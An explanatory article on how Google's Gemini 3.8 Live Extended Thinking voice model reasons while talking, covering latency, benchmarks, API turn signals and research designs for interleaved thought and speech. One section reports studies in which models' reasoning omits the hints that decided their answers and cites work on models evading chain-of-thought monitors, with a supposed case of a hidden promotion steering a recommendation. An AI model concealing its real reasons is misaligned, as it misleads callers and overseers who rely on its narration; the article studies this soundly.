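# Reasoning while speaking in Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking

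## Why thinking is difficult in a live voice conversation

Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is a voice model that Google released on 15 September 2026. People speak to it and it answers aloud. It can keep up the conversation while it works out the answer to a hard request, whereas a voice model would ordinarily stay silent until it had finished. Google calls this "background reasoning" in the release notes for its Gemini developer interface (Google, 2026).

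Google released a cheaper model, Gemini 3.8 Live, on the same day and recommends it as the default for most voice applications. Developers use both models through the Live API, which streams audio, video and text to and from Google's live models. Other people use Extended Thinking in Gemini Live (the spoken mode of the Gemini app), Gmail and the note-taking app Keep, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026). The announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026), emphasizes natural conversation. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the launch as an attempt to fix delays in voice agents. Those delays come partly from the way language models reason.

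### Tokens and thinking tokens

A language model reads and generates tokens, which are small units of text or sound. In English text, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model generates tokens one at a time, and each depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot skip ahead.

Thinking tokens are tokens that a model generates to work out an answer and that the user does not hear. They help with problems that take several steps. Suppose that everyone in a puzzle either always lies or always tells the truth. Ana tells the truth, Ben says that Ana lies, and Carla says that Ben lies. To decide whether Carla tells the truth, you first work out that Ben lies, and from that you can tell that Carla tells the truth. A model that has to open with "yes" or "no" must do all of this within the fixed amount of computation that goes into a single token. That may work for three people,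 but it works much less well for eight. A model that thinks first can write down "Ben lies" and use that result in the next step, so it never has to do more than one step in a single token.

This is why more thinking usually improves answers to questions with several steps but does little for a question about a shop's opening hours. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* says the process significantly improves reasoning and multi-step planning, and lists coding, advanced mathematics and data analysis as tasks that benefit.

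If a model generates *r* tokens per second and thinks for *N* tokens before it starts to answer, the user waits an extra *N*/*r* seconds. For example, at 200 tokens per second (an illustrative figure, not one from Google), 400 thinking tokens add two seconds.

Google lets developers roughly control *N* through a setting called the thinking level. In its documentation for text models, Google Cloud recommends the low level, which limits the model to fewer thinking tokens, for simple tasks where speed is essential, and notes that the medium level has a shorter delay than the high one. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 guide to a text model, adds that thinking and the answer share one length limit, so a model that thinks for too long can run out of room for its answer. The Chinese edition, *Gemini 4 Argon 的新功能*, includes a table showing that the high level uses the most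 tokens and has the longest wait before the first token, while the low level may give worse results on hard tasks. It recommends testing all three levels and using the lowest that is good enough.

### Cascades and audio-to-audio models

The older kind of voice system, called a cascade, chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, describes the default system of the voice company ElevenLabs, in which Scribe v2 Realtime transcribes, GPT-4o Mini writes and Eleven v3 speaks. Every hand-over can add delay, and a plain transcript loses the speaker's tone and hesitation.

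An audio-to-audio model takes in speech and produces speech directly. Both Gemini 3.8 Live models work this way, as does their predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google released on 26 March 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists "acoustic nuance detection" among that model's strengths, which a cascade working from a bare transcript can't offer. But a week after the 3.8 Live launch, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, a text-to-speech model it recommends for uses including real-time cascades.

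Replacing a cascade with an audio-to-audio model removes the hand-overs, but the model still has to think for *N*/*r* seconds, whether its input is text or audio.

### Why silence is worse in speech than in text

A three-second wait matters little to someone who has typed a question, because the screen shows that something is happening and they can look away and read the answer later. On a voice call, the caller hears only silence, and may take it for reluctance or a dropped connection, or assume that the other side did not hear. The natural reaction is to say "hello?" or repeat the question, perhaps just as the answer begins.

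People are used to very short gaps between speakers. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed responses to yes-or-no questions in recordings of everyday conversation in ten languages and found an average gap of 208 milliseconds. A model that thought for two seconds before answering would leave a gap almost ten times as long.

Speech is too slow for a voice model to think aloud before answering, as a text model can by printing its working above the answer. English speakers manage roughly 150 words a minute, so the 400 thinking tokens from the example above, about 300 words, would take two minutes to say. Listeners can't skim the working to get to the result, as readers can.

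### Response time and time to answer

Response time is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the reply. It differs from time to answer, which is measured from the same point until the model speaks the substantive answer.

Suppose a caller asks which of two flights is cheaper with baggage fees included. The voice model says "let me check that" 0.8 seconds after the question and names the cheaper flight at five seconds. Its response time is 0.8 seconds, and its time to answer is five seconds. If it had stayed silent until it named the flight, both would be five seconds. The caller gets the answer at the same moment either way, but the two calls would feel quite different.

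The short phrase in that example is a filler, and Wheatley mentions "let me check that" as one of the early verbal cues that the 3.8 Live models can give. A filler shortens the response time but not the time to answer, which gets slightly longer if the answer has to wait for the phrase to end. A model that reasons while it talks could in principle do better than a filler, because it can say something useful in the meantime, but a short response time still wouldn't prove that the answer came quickly.

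Published tests do not always report both delays. For text models, Artificial Analysis reports the time to the first token separately from the time to the first token of the answer. For voice models, the only delay reported in its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* is "time to first audio", which is the response time.

OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime-2 shows how much that measure can leave out. In late November 2026, the leaderboard listed it at 96.6% on a test of spoken reasoning with the high thinking level and 71.8% with the minimal level, with response times of 1.14 and 1.12 seconds. Taken at face value, the high level scored about 25 percentage points more and took only 0.02 seconds longer to respond. The model may say a filler phrase first, or do part of its thinking while the user is still asking the question. Faster computing could also explain part of the result,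 since Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the high level at 2.33 seconds in June, when it announced its index of voice models. Only a measurement of time to answer would settle which explanation is right.

### The trade-off in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

Google's previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, was more accurate but slower to respond when it thought more. It has thinking levels from minimal to high, and Artificial Analysis tested it at both ends on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. At the high level it got 95.9% right, with a response time of 2.98 seconds. At the minimal level it got 70.5% right, with a response time of 0.96 seconds. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported these figures from the March launch. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), gives the same two accuracy scores,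 and Artificial Analysis repeated the 2.98 seconds in June. By late November, the figures on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard had barely changed, at 96.6% in 2.99 seconds and 71.3% in 0.96 seconds.

Thinking reduced wrong answers from about 295 in a thousand to about 41, which is roughly six out of every seven errors removed. It also tripled the wait.

Other tests of the same model gave less uniform results. Those below date from March to November 2026. The data company Scale AI ran the test of long dialogues, and the other results come from Artificial Analysis.

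| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | Minimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken reasoning questions (Big Bench Audio) | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Response time on those questions | 2.98 s | 0.96 s |
| Long spoken dialogues (Audio MultiChallenge) | 36.1% | 26.8% |
| Simulated customer-service cases resolved (τ-Voice 2.0) | 37.7% | 26.2% |
| Everyday tasks completed with live participants (Speech Agent Arena) | 71.8% | 74.6% |
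| Participants' preference (Elo rating) | 1,014 | 1,046 |
| Cost per hour of input audio | $1.75 | $1.50 |

Thinking helped when the model had to keep track of several things at once, as in a long dialogue or a customer-service case. It didn't help on the everyday tasks of the Speech Agent Arena, such as ordering a takeaway, where the minimal level did slightly better. The two levels differ in price by only 25 cents an hour, so for a developer the main drawback of the higher level is the two extra seconds of delay.

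It is harder to tell how much listeners mind those seconds. In the Arena, paid participants discuss the same task with two unnamed voice models in separate live conversations, then vote for the one they prefer. These votes determine each model's Elo rating. Artificial Analysis found that preference generally rose as response time fell. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the minimal level led the ranking with 1,046 points and a response time of 0.96 seconds, while Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had 699 points and a response time of 1.54 seconds.

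But half a second can hardly explain a gap of almost 350 points, and Artificial Analysis found in reviewing conversations that the preferred models also tended to sound more natural and produce fewer audio glitches. The two thinking levels of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live are easier to compare because they use the same underlying model. The high level ranked second overall despite its 2.98-second response time. It scored 32 points below the minimal level, which under the standard Elo formula means participants would choose the minimal level about 55% of the time, a mild preference.

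Even that comparison has a weakness, because the response times and the votes come from different tasks. The response times are averages over Big Bench Audio, according to the chart captions in Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard. The votes come from conversations about takeaways and opening hours. A model probably thinks for less time about opening hours than about a logic puzzle. If so, the participants never sat through anything like three seconds of silence, and their votes understate how annoying it would be.

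People also sometimes vote for a fast, pleasant voice even when the model has failed at the task. At the minimal level, the model failed to complete about a quarter of the tasks. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations can sound as though the requested action went through when it did not, so the caller may only discover the failure later.

Google's previous generation showed the same pattern more starkly. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog scores 68.6% on Big Bench Audio with a wait of 0.63 seconds, and its thinking version scores 90.7% with a wait of 3.87 seconds. The next generation's thinking version was more accurate and almost a second faster, but developers still had to pick a thinking level without knowing what the caller would ask. A single call can include both a question about opening hours and a complaint that takes six steps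 to work through.

Two seconds is also about as long as it takes to say "let me check that for you".

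## How the model thinks in the background while it talks

Extended Thinking starts talking before it has worked out its answer and keeps thinking while it talks. A caller who asks a hard question first hears a filler, then perhaps a remark or two about the model's progress, then the answer.

Google describes this background thinking only briefly. Its *Gemini Live API Development Skill* (2026), a set of instructions for AI coding assistants, describes "multi-step background reasoning with spoken conversational fillers". Google DeepMind's product page, *Live dialogue*, says the model "thinks and narrates its progress in real time". On launch day, Google published a developer page, *Thinking in the Live API*. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, that page covers fillers, a status signal for background work, and when to choose Extended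 Thinking over the standard model.

These descriptions cover what a caller hears and what an app receives, but not whether a single network produces both the reasoning and the speech.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a caller asks which of two phone plans is cheaper over 24 months. Plan A costs $40 a month plus a $120 fee, and plan B costs $46 a month with no fee. Plan A comes to 24 × $40 + $120 = $1,080 and plan B to 24 × $46 = $1,104, so plan A is $24 cheaper.

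The app streams the caller's voice to Google's server, which uses voice activity detection to distinguish speech from silence and determine when the question is over. By default, the server waits for about 800 milliseconds of silence, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which recommends a setting between 500 and 800 milliseconds.

A shorter wait would make replies faster, but people pause in the middle of sentences. If the server waited only 200 milliseconds, it might treat "plan A is forty dollars a month" as a complete turn because the caller stopped for breath before mentioning the fee. If the model started work on that fragment, it would price plan A at $960, leaving out the fee. An app can avoid most of the wait by detecting the end of speech itself and signalling it to the server, but it then risks cutting the caller off too.

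The timings in the timeline below are invented for illustration. They assume five seconds of thinking, 0.2 seconds to start each remark, and speech at 150 words a minute. The last column shows two signals that the app receives, `turnComplete` and `interaction_status`.

| Seconds after the caller stops | What happens | Signals to the app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | The server treats the question as finished and thinking starts | IN_PROGRESS |
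| 1.0 | The model says "Let me add those up" | IN_PROGRESS |
| 3.0 | The filler ends and thinking continues | `turnComplete: true`, IN_PROGRESS |
| 4.0 | The model says "I'm including plan A's fee" | IN_PROGRESS |
| 5.8 | Thinking ends while the model is still speaking | IN_PROGRESS |
| 6.0 | The progress report ends | `turnComplete: true`, IN_PROGRESS |
| 6.2 | The model says "Plan A is cheaper, by 24 dollars" | IN_PROGRESS |
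| 9.0 | The answer ends | `turnComplete: true`, IDLE |

Google documents that `turnComplete: true` can arrive while the model is still working. Here it arrives after every remark, which is an assumption.

The response time in this call is 1.0 seconds and the time to answer is 6.2 seconds. A model that thought in silence would have started its answer at 6.0 seconds, so talking delays the answer by 0.2 seconds but cuts the longest silence from six seconds to one. Without the progress report, the caller would have heard nothing between 3.0 and 6.0 seconds.

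The 0.2 seconds arise because the model has to finish its sentence before starting the answer. On an easy question, speaking first can lose more time than it saves. At the 200 tokens per second used earlier, five seconds of thinking is 1,000 tokens, which is a lot for two multiplications. If the thinking took one second instead, a silent model could answer at 2.0 seconds, while a model that had started on "Let me add those up" would be talking until 3.0 and would answer at 3.2.

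A filler is worth saying only before thinking for a long time, but the model has to choose whether to say one before it has done the thinking. The capabilities guide has no setting for fillers or progress reports, which suggests that Google leaves the choice to the model. A developer could presumably ask for fewer in the model's written instructions.

The example also assumes that the model thinks as fast while talking as it would in silence. If speech and thinking share the same computing capacity, the thinking could take longer than five seconds, and talking would delay the answer more than it does in the example.

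### What the model can say before it knows the answer

The model can say "Let me add those up" without committing to anything, but a progress report can be more useful because it shows the caller how the model has understood the question. A caller who hears "I'm including plan A's fee" and knows that the shop has waived the fee can say so immediately instead of waiting for a wrong answer.

Reporting a partial result can also mislead the caller. Plan A costs $6 a month less than plan B but starts $120 behind, so it takes 20 months to catch up. A model that worked through the contract month by month would find plan B ahead for most of the contract. If it truthfully reported "plan B is ahead so far", a caller in a hurry might hang up and buy plan B, which costs more over the full contract.

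Mistakes are easier to fix in text, because an app can hold back or replace a draft before anyone reads it. Once a voice model has spoken, it can only correct itself aloud. Progress reports are safer when they mention details from the question, such as the fee or the 24 months, or the result of a finished step, such as plan A's total.

In the example's five seconds of thinking, the model could speak about 12 words, less than 2% of what it generates as thinking tokens. Its narration is therefore either a very small part of that thinking or a very compressed version of it.

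### The thinking levels

The developer chooses a thinking level in the settings that the app sends when it opens a connection. Extended Thinking accepts low, medium and high. It does not accept minimal, the default in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, so developers moving an app from that model have to change the level if they had explicitly set it to minimal. Google does not explain the omission, but the likely reason is that people who want the shortest delay can now use the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Live, which has no adjustable thinking level.

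Google's guide gives no default thinking level for Extended Thinking, although its sample code selects low. The *Gemini Live API* documentation from LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, lists low as the default when developers reach the model through LiveKit's hosted service. That may be Google's default or LiveKit's choice, so developers who care about the level should set it explicitly.

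In Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a higher thinking level meant a longer silence before the reply. Background reasoning should change that. If the high level doubled the thinking time in the phone-plan call from five seconds to ten, the filler would still start at 1.0 seconds, so the response time would stay the same. The answer would come at about 11 seconds, and the model would have to fill five more seconds, perhaps with two more short remarks.

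LiveKit still warns that more thinking adds delay, but its warning covers several generations of Gemini models and does not distinguish the time until the model first responds from the time until it gives an answer. Extended Thinking should mostly increase the second. A caller asking about a phone bill may accept one progress report while waiting, but three would probably sound like stalling.

The thinking level applies to a whole session, in which the caller might ask anything, and this was already a difficulty with the older model. Background reasoning makes a high level less risky because the model no longer has to stay silent while it thinks for a long time. But an easy question still gets a late answer if the model thinks about it for too long.

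### Why the end of a turn is no longer the end of the work

Software that uses a voice model has to detect when a reply is over. In the Live API, the server sends the reply in small pieces of audio, followed by the signal `turnComplete: true`. If the model thinks first and talks afterwards, this one signal is enough, because the model has no work left when it stops talking.

With Extended Thinking, the model can keep reasoning in the background after it stops talking, so `turnComplete: true` does not necessarily mean the session is idle. Google tells developers to check `interaction_status` instead, which is IN_PROGRESS while the model is working and IDLE when it has finished.

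Google does not say what happens to an app that ignores the status, but several failures follow from how the signals work. The simplest is that the app closes the session too early. Some of Google's sample programs for the standard Gemini 3.8 Live collect messages until `turnComplete` arrives and then close the session. If a developer copied one of these and changed only the model's name, the program would disconnect at 3.0 seconds in the phone-plan call, and the caller would hear only "Let me add those up."

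An app that stays connected could still cut off the answer. Many apps send the model a new instruction when a turn ends, for example to ask whether the caller needs anything else. The Live API's `send_client_content` command adds such text to a conversation. If the app marks the text as a complete turn, the command "unconditionally interrupts generation", in Google's words. An instruction sent at 3.0 seconds could stop the model before it had compared the plans, and the caller would hear "Is there anything else?" before the answer to the original question.

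Google has dealt with a similar problem in robotics. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model has a version that runs on the Live API, and developers can keep it going by sending regular messages called heartbeats. On 12 September 2026, Tech Dev Notes recorded a change to Google's guide for that version. The guide now includes a warning that heartbeats can interrupt reasoning if they are sent on a timer without checking whether the model is busy. Its sample code waits for the current turn to finish before sending the next heartbeat. That precaution would not be enough for Extended Thinking, because its reasoning can continue after a turn finishes.

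Other mistakes would be harder to notice. A call log that saves everything up to the first `turnComplete` would record "Let me add those up" as the model's reply. An automated test that stops at the same point would mark that filler as a wrong answer, making the model look faster and less accurate than it is. Call-centre software that asks "are you still there?" after a few seconds of quiet could talk over a model that was about to answer.

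The app should keep receiving and playing audio until the status is IDLE. `turnComplete` still signals that the model has paused. The app should leave the microphone on during the pause because background reasoning is meant to let the conversation continue.

A single message from the server can contain several parts, such as a piece of audio and its transcript. An app that reads only the first part of each message can lose some of the reply, even if it waits for the right status.

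### How far to trust the narration and the thought summaries

The caller learns about the model's reasoning only from what it says aloud. A developer can also get short written versions of its thinking, called thought summaries, by setting `includeThoughts` to true. Google says in its general guide to thinking that these summaries give insight into the model's internal reasoning.

Thought summaries are separate from transcripts. The Live API can transcribe everything the model says, but not its thoughts. LiveKit's Google plugin also leaves the model's thoughts out of its transcripts. A manager who reviews a call from such a transcript therefore sees the fillers, progress reports and answer that the caller heard, but no additional reasoning.

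Both accounts leave things out because they are short. A more serious problem is that even the full thinking may not give the real reasons for an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its thinking 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

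Those researchers read the models' full thinking. A summary of thinking that never mentions the hint is very unlikely to mention it either.

The same thing could happen on the phone-plan call. Suppose the shop's written instructions to the model list plan B as this month's promotion, and the model recommends plan B, explaining that it has no fee. The promotion might have been the deciding factor without appearing in the narration or the thought summary, and the explanation would still sound reasonable.

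A model's description of its own arithmetic can be wrong too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. So "I'm adding up the monthly payments" may describe how people do such sums rather than what the model did.

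There is a good argument for trusting the model's thinking more on hard problems, such as the eight-person puzzle about liars, because the model can hardly solve them without writing it down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this argument. It separates thinking that merely justifies an answer from thinking the model needs to reach one, and finds that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing when it needs the thinking.

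By that reasoning, thought summaries should be most informative on the difficult requests for which Google recommends Extended Thinking. The phone-plan sum is a poor example because a capable model could do it with very little written reasoning. But the argument applies to the full thinking, and even on a hard problem a summary can leave out the step that mattered.

The narration also raises the question of whether the part of the system that speaks can access the thinking. If it can, "I'm including plan A's fee" may describe a step the model has just taken. Otherwise, the remark is a plausible guess about what somebody working on the question would be doing, and the caller would hear the same words either way.

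These experiments used text models from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages do not apply to Extended Thinking. Google's capabilities guide gives no test results on how well the model's narration or summaries match its reasoning. An outside tester could repeat the hint experiment with spoken questions and check both the narration and the summaries for any mention of the hint. Comparing the two with each other would be easier but would prove less, because they could agree and both be wrong.

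For now, the most trustworthy parts of the narration are those a listener can check. A caller can do the arithmetic to confirm that plan A comes to $1,080, but can't confirm a remark like "I'm double-checking the total".

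## Designs that let a model think and speak at once

Google's developer documentation leaves the internal design of Extended Thinking open, including how Google trained the model to narrate its progress.

Google's model cards cover its models' known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the card for a related set of audio models. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists a single card for Gemini 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking and two text-to-speech models. Google DeepMind last updated that card on 24 September 2026, nine days after the launch.

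The version number doesn't reliably indicate which model Google started from. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes a model with the same number that builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash and produces only text. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the known limitations of the previous voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which suggests that the voice model was based on Gemini 3 Pro and not on a Flash model. Extended Thinking may have a similar origin.

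Researchers outside Google have published several designs that let a model think and speak at once, and have tested them on smaller models. These designs show how a model could do what Extended Thinking does, but any resemblance to Google's design is only inferred. Google calls the thinking in the standard Gemini 3.8 Live "interleaved reasoning". Researchers commonly use the same term for designs that alternate thought and speech, but Google may not use the same method.

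### How much thinking fits into speech

Most of these designs work because a model generates speech faster than the audio plays. It may need only half a second to produce two seconds of audio, so it can think for the remaining second and a half.

A model that generates *r* tokens per second can generate *r* × *d* tokens while a chunk of speech lasting *d* seconds plays. If each chunk takes *s* tokens to produce, the model needs *s* of those tokens for the next chunk, or the audio will run out. That leaves *r* × *d* − *s* tokens for thinking.

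For example, if a model generates *r* = 100 tokens per second and each chunk of speech lasts *d* = 2 seconds and uses *s* = 50 tokens, the model has 100 × 2 − 50 = 150 thinking tokens per chunk. A question that needs 1,500 thinking tokens then takes ten chunks, or 20 seconds of speech. A model that thought before speaking would finish thinking in 15 seconds, but the caller would hear nothing during that time.

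Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the reply is. For a 20-second explanation, a model that thinks first is silent for 15 seconds and finishes speaking after 35, while a model that thinks as it speaks finishes after about 20. For a three-second sentence, the model that thinks first finishes after 18 seconds, while the other finishes after 23 and has to fill the first 20 with other speech.

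The result also depends on hardware speed. At 50 tokens per second, only 50 thinking tokens fit into each chunk, and the same question takes a minute of speech, compared with 30 seconds of silence. At 25 tokens per second, producing the speech uses every token, so no thinking happens. At 200 tokens per second, the question takes 8.6 seconds of speech or 7.5 seconds of silence, and the difference hardly matters.

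A separate reasoner wouldn't have to produce the speech, so at 100 tokens per second it would finish its 1,500 tokens in 15 seconds, as fast as the silent model, while a second model kept talking. It could also keep thinking when there was nothing useful to say. But two models need more computing capacity than one, and if they share a chip, each may run more slowly.

### Alternating chunks of thought and speech

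The arithmetic above closely follows a calculation by Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *STITCH*. They modified GLM-4-Voice, a voice model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). GLM-4-Voice normally alternates between generating 13 text tokens and generating 26 speech tokens that pronounce them. The text tokens are a script for the voice, so the model converts all of them to speech.

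STITCH adds chunks of text that the model does not say. In each round, the model generates up to 100 thinking tokens, 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. A decoder turns the speech tokens into about two seconds of audio, and the model generates the next round while that audio plays. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the model generated about 80 tokens per second, or 160 in two seconds. The text and speech took up 39 of those, which left room for 121 thinking tokens, so with a limit of 100 the model could finish each round before the audio ended.

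The researchers trained one version that starts with a chunk of thought and another that starts with speech. The version that speaks first must generate 39 tokens before it can make a sound, which takes about half a second at 80 tokens per second. The version that thinks first must generate 139 tokens, which takes 1.7 seconds. For comparison, they also trained a model that finishes thinking before it speaks. It used an average of 360 thinking tokens on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, so the wait would be about five seconds. These estimates leave out the time needed to process the question and synthesize the audio.

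Both versions of STITCH came close to the silent thinker in accuracy. Averaged over five sets of spoken maths problems, the silent thinker scored 79.1%, while STITCH scored 78.7% when it started with thought and 78.0% when it started with speech. A model trained on the same questions and answers, but without the reasoning, scored 63.0%. The researchers calculated these scores from the text tokens. When they transcribed the audio instead, accuracy was about 3% to 6% lower.

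A model can start speaking before it reasons and lose only one point. Chiang and colleagues found that the first chunk of speech usually just rephrases the question, which takes no reasoning. By the time the reply reaches a result, the model has had several rounds of reasoning to work it out.

The STITCH paper also tested whether the speech depends on the thinking or merely runs alongside it. The test replaced STITCH's thoughts with text from other models, cut into chunks of the usual size. Thoughts from stronger models generally made the spoken answers more accurate, and thoughts from the very small Llama-3.2-1B made them less accurate, so the speech must have been using the thoughts. Nobody outside Google can run this test on Extended Thinking, because it requires control over the hidden tokens.

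On slower hardware, a developer can shorten the chunks of thought without retraining the model. The model kept at least 90% of its accuracy with 80 tokens per chunk.

STITCH's more awkward limit is that the thinking has to end before the speech does. The researchers discarded every training example in which the thinking needed more chunks than the reply. That was reasonable for GSM8K, where a typical reply had 3.2 chunks of thought and 5.7 of speech. But a hard scheduling problem might need 3,000 thinking tokens and have a one-word answer. At 100 tokens per chunk, STITCH would have to talk for a minute to finish thinking.

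Extended Thinking can keep reasoning after it stops talking, so it cannot be following STITCH's schedule exactly. A modified version of STITCH could allow reasoning after speech ends by letting the model generate several chunks of thought in a row.

### Finer mixing, and a return to phrases

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alternates much faster between speaking and thinking. The model generates two spoken tokens, then eight silent thinking tokens, and repeats. At about 100 tokens per second, it produces 80 thinking tokens and 20 spoken tokens each second. The 1,500 thinking tokens in the illustrative example would take just under 19 seconds.

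Twenty spoken tokens are roughly five words, though, and people speak at about half that rate, so the script gets further ahead of the voice as the reply goes on. For words that the caller hears ten seconds into the reply, the model had about five seconds to think before choosing them. A schedule closer to the speed of speech would have given it nearly twice as long.

On Spoken-MQA, a set of about 2,300 spoken maths questions, the model scored 68.6%, compared with 63.7% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni model it started from. The score rose most in plain arithmetic, from 64.9% to 77.3%. On word problems, which make up almost nine tenths of the test, it rose from 64.0% to 68.1%. Qwen2.5-Omni speaks its reasoning aloud, so its replies averaged 116 words, compared with 43 for the newer model. At 150 words a minute, those replies take 46 and 17 seconds.

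Part of the gain may come from the training data, since Xie and colleagues trained their model on three million maths problems. Their comparison doesn't include a silently thinking model trained on the same problems, so it doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of thinking while speaking.

*Thinking-while-speaking* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents InterRS, a successor to Mini-Omni-Reasoner that starts from the same Qwen model. InterRS scores 74.4% on Spoken-MQA, compared with the paper's figure of 69.0% for Mini-Omni-Reasoner, and needed only about 12,000 training examples. It switches between thinking and speaking at natural pauses. Each spoken unit is a short sentence or a point that a person might make in one breath, and the model produces about four times as much thought as speech for each one.

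Pauses of varying length create a risk that one long thought will leave the caller in silence. Du and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favours those that score well. Part of the score depends on the length of each thought. For a thought of *L* words and a target of *T* words, it is

1 − ((*L* − *T*) / (*T*/2))²,

with a minimum of zero. If the target were 40 words, a thought of 40 words would score 1, one of 50 words 0.75, and one of 60 words nothing. A thought of 20 words would also score nothing, so the model can't do well by skipping the thinking.

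InterRS also solved 42.6% of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, like the one with Ana, Ben and Carla. A version that thinks first solved 42.1%, and a version trained to reason briefly aloud solved 28.6%.

Du and colleagues report that InterRS achieves an overall gain of 13% over brief spoken reasoning, but this overstates its advantage because training lowered the brief version's score on Spoken-MQA from 69.4% to 53.2%. InterRS beats the untrained version by five points on that test. The researchers record speed only as a yes or no for "instant response", without timings.

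### Separate models for thinking and speaking

Alternating designs require a network to pause its reasoning every few tokens to speak and then resume, which networks don't learn to do in ordinary training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind-Paced Speaking*, argue that the constant switching harms the reasoning, and divide the work between two copies of the voice model Step-Audio 2.

One copy only thinks. Every 80 tokens, it passes what it has written to the other copy, which only speaks. The speaker receives the question, all the thinking so far and everything it has already said. It then generates the next 100 tokens of the reply, 20 of text and 80 of sound, while the thinker continues.

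The speaker's input is always a question, some thinking and the beginning of an answer, in the order that reasoning models already use. The only difference is that the thinking may be incomplete. To prepare the model for this, Wu and colleagues trained it on examples in which they had deleted the later reasoning steps but kept the correct answer.

On Spoken-MQA, the pair scored 92.8% when the speaker started immediately and 93.9% when it waited for the first 80 thinking tokens. The score was 93.0% when all the thinking was done before any speech, and 70.6% without thinking. Most of the pair's lead over Mini-Omni-Reasoner, which scored 68.6%, probably comes from a stronger starting model, because the original Step-Audio 2 already scored 88.8%. It is more informative to compare the pair with the setup that finished thinking before speaking, and those scores differ by less than one percentage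 point.

Wu and colleagues say the method underlies Step-Audio R1.1, a model released by their company, StepFun. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime was leading the Big Bench Audio test with 97.0%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

Extended Thinking can keep working after it stops talking. Either a separate reasoner or a single network that can switch between thought, speech and silence would easily explain this, and a caller could not tell which design was in use.

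### Thinking while the user is still talking

A model can also start thinking before the user has finished asking. *SHANKS* (2025) describes a model that receives speech in chunks of fixed length and thinks about each chunk while the next one arrives. Each thought can be up to *r* × *d* tokens long, with no tokens subtracted for speech, because the model isn't speaking at that point.

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens per second and receives a ten-second question in two-second chunks. It can start thinking after the first chunk and generate 800 tokens in the eight seconds before the user stops talking. If the question needs 1,500 tokens of thinking, the remaining 700 take seven seconds, compared with 15 if the model had started thinking only after the question ended. The model could generate those 700 tokens while speaking.

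A model can also use the pause at the end of a question, since the 800 milliseconds that Google's server waits by default are enough to generate another 80 tokens at the same speed.

The researchers built one version from Qwen2.5-Omni, whose reasoning part originally sent every token it generated to the part that speaks. They trained the model to mark some of its text as thinking, and it does not speak that text.

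Early thinking works best when people state the facts first and the question last, as in a maths problem, and less well when an important detail comes at the end. If a model started on the phone-plan question before hearing plan A's fee, it would calculate the wrong bill. It could still correct the mistake before the caller heard it, but it would have wasted some of its head start.

### Stock fillers and live progress reports

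The easiest way to cover a silence is to have the app play a recorded phrase. When the user stops speaking, the app starts a timer. If no audio has arrived from the model after, say, 700 milliseconds, the app plays "let me think" and holds back the model's reply until the phrase has ended. This works with any voice model and needs no training. Because the phrase contains no information about the question, it can't contradict the answer.

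"Let me think" also covers very little time, lasting just over a second at an ordinary speaking pace. Filling a 13-second wait would take about eleven repetitions. Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* that repeated stock phrases reduce the silence but give the listener little information about the task or the model's progress.

Eight days after Google launched Extended Thinking, Meta published a design that replaces the recording with a small language model. The main model, which has seven billion parameters, does the reasoning while the small one, which has half a billion, produces short remarks about it. A shared speech generator voices both the remarks and the final answer.

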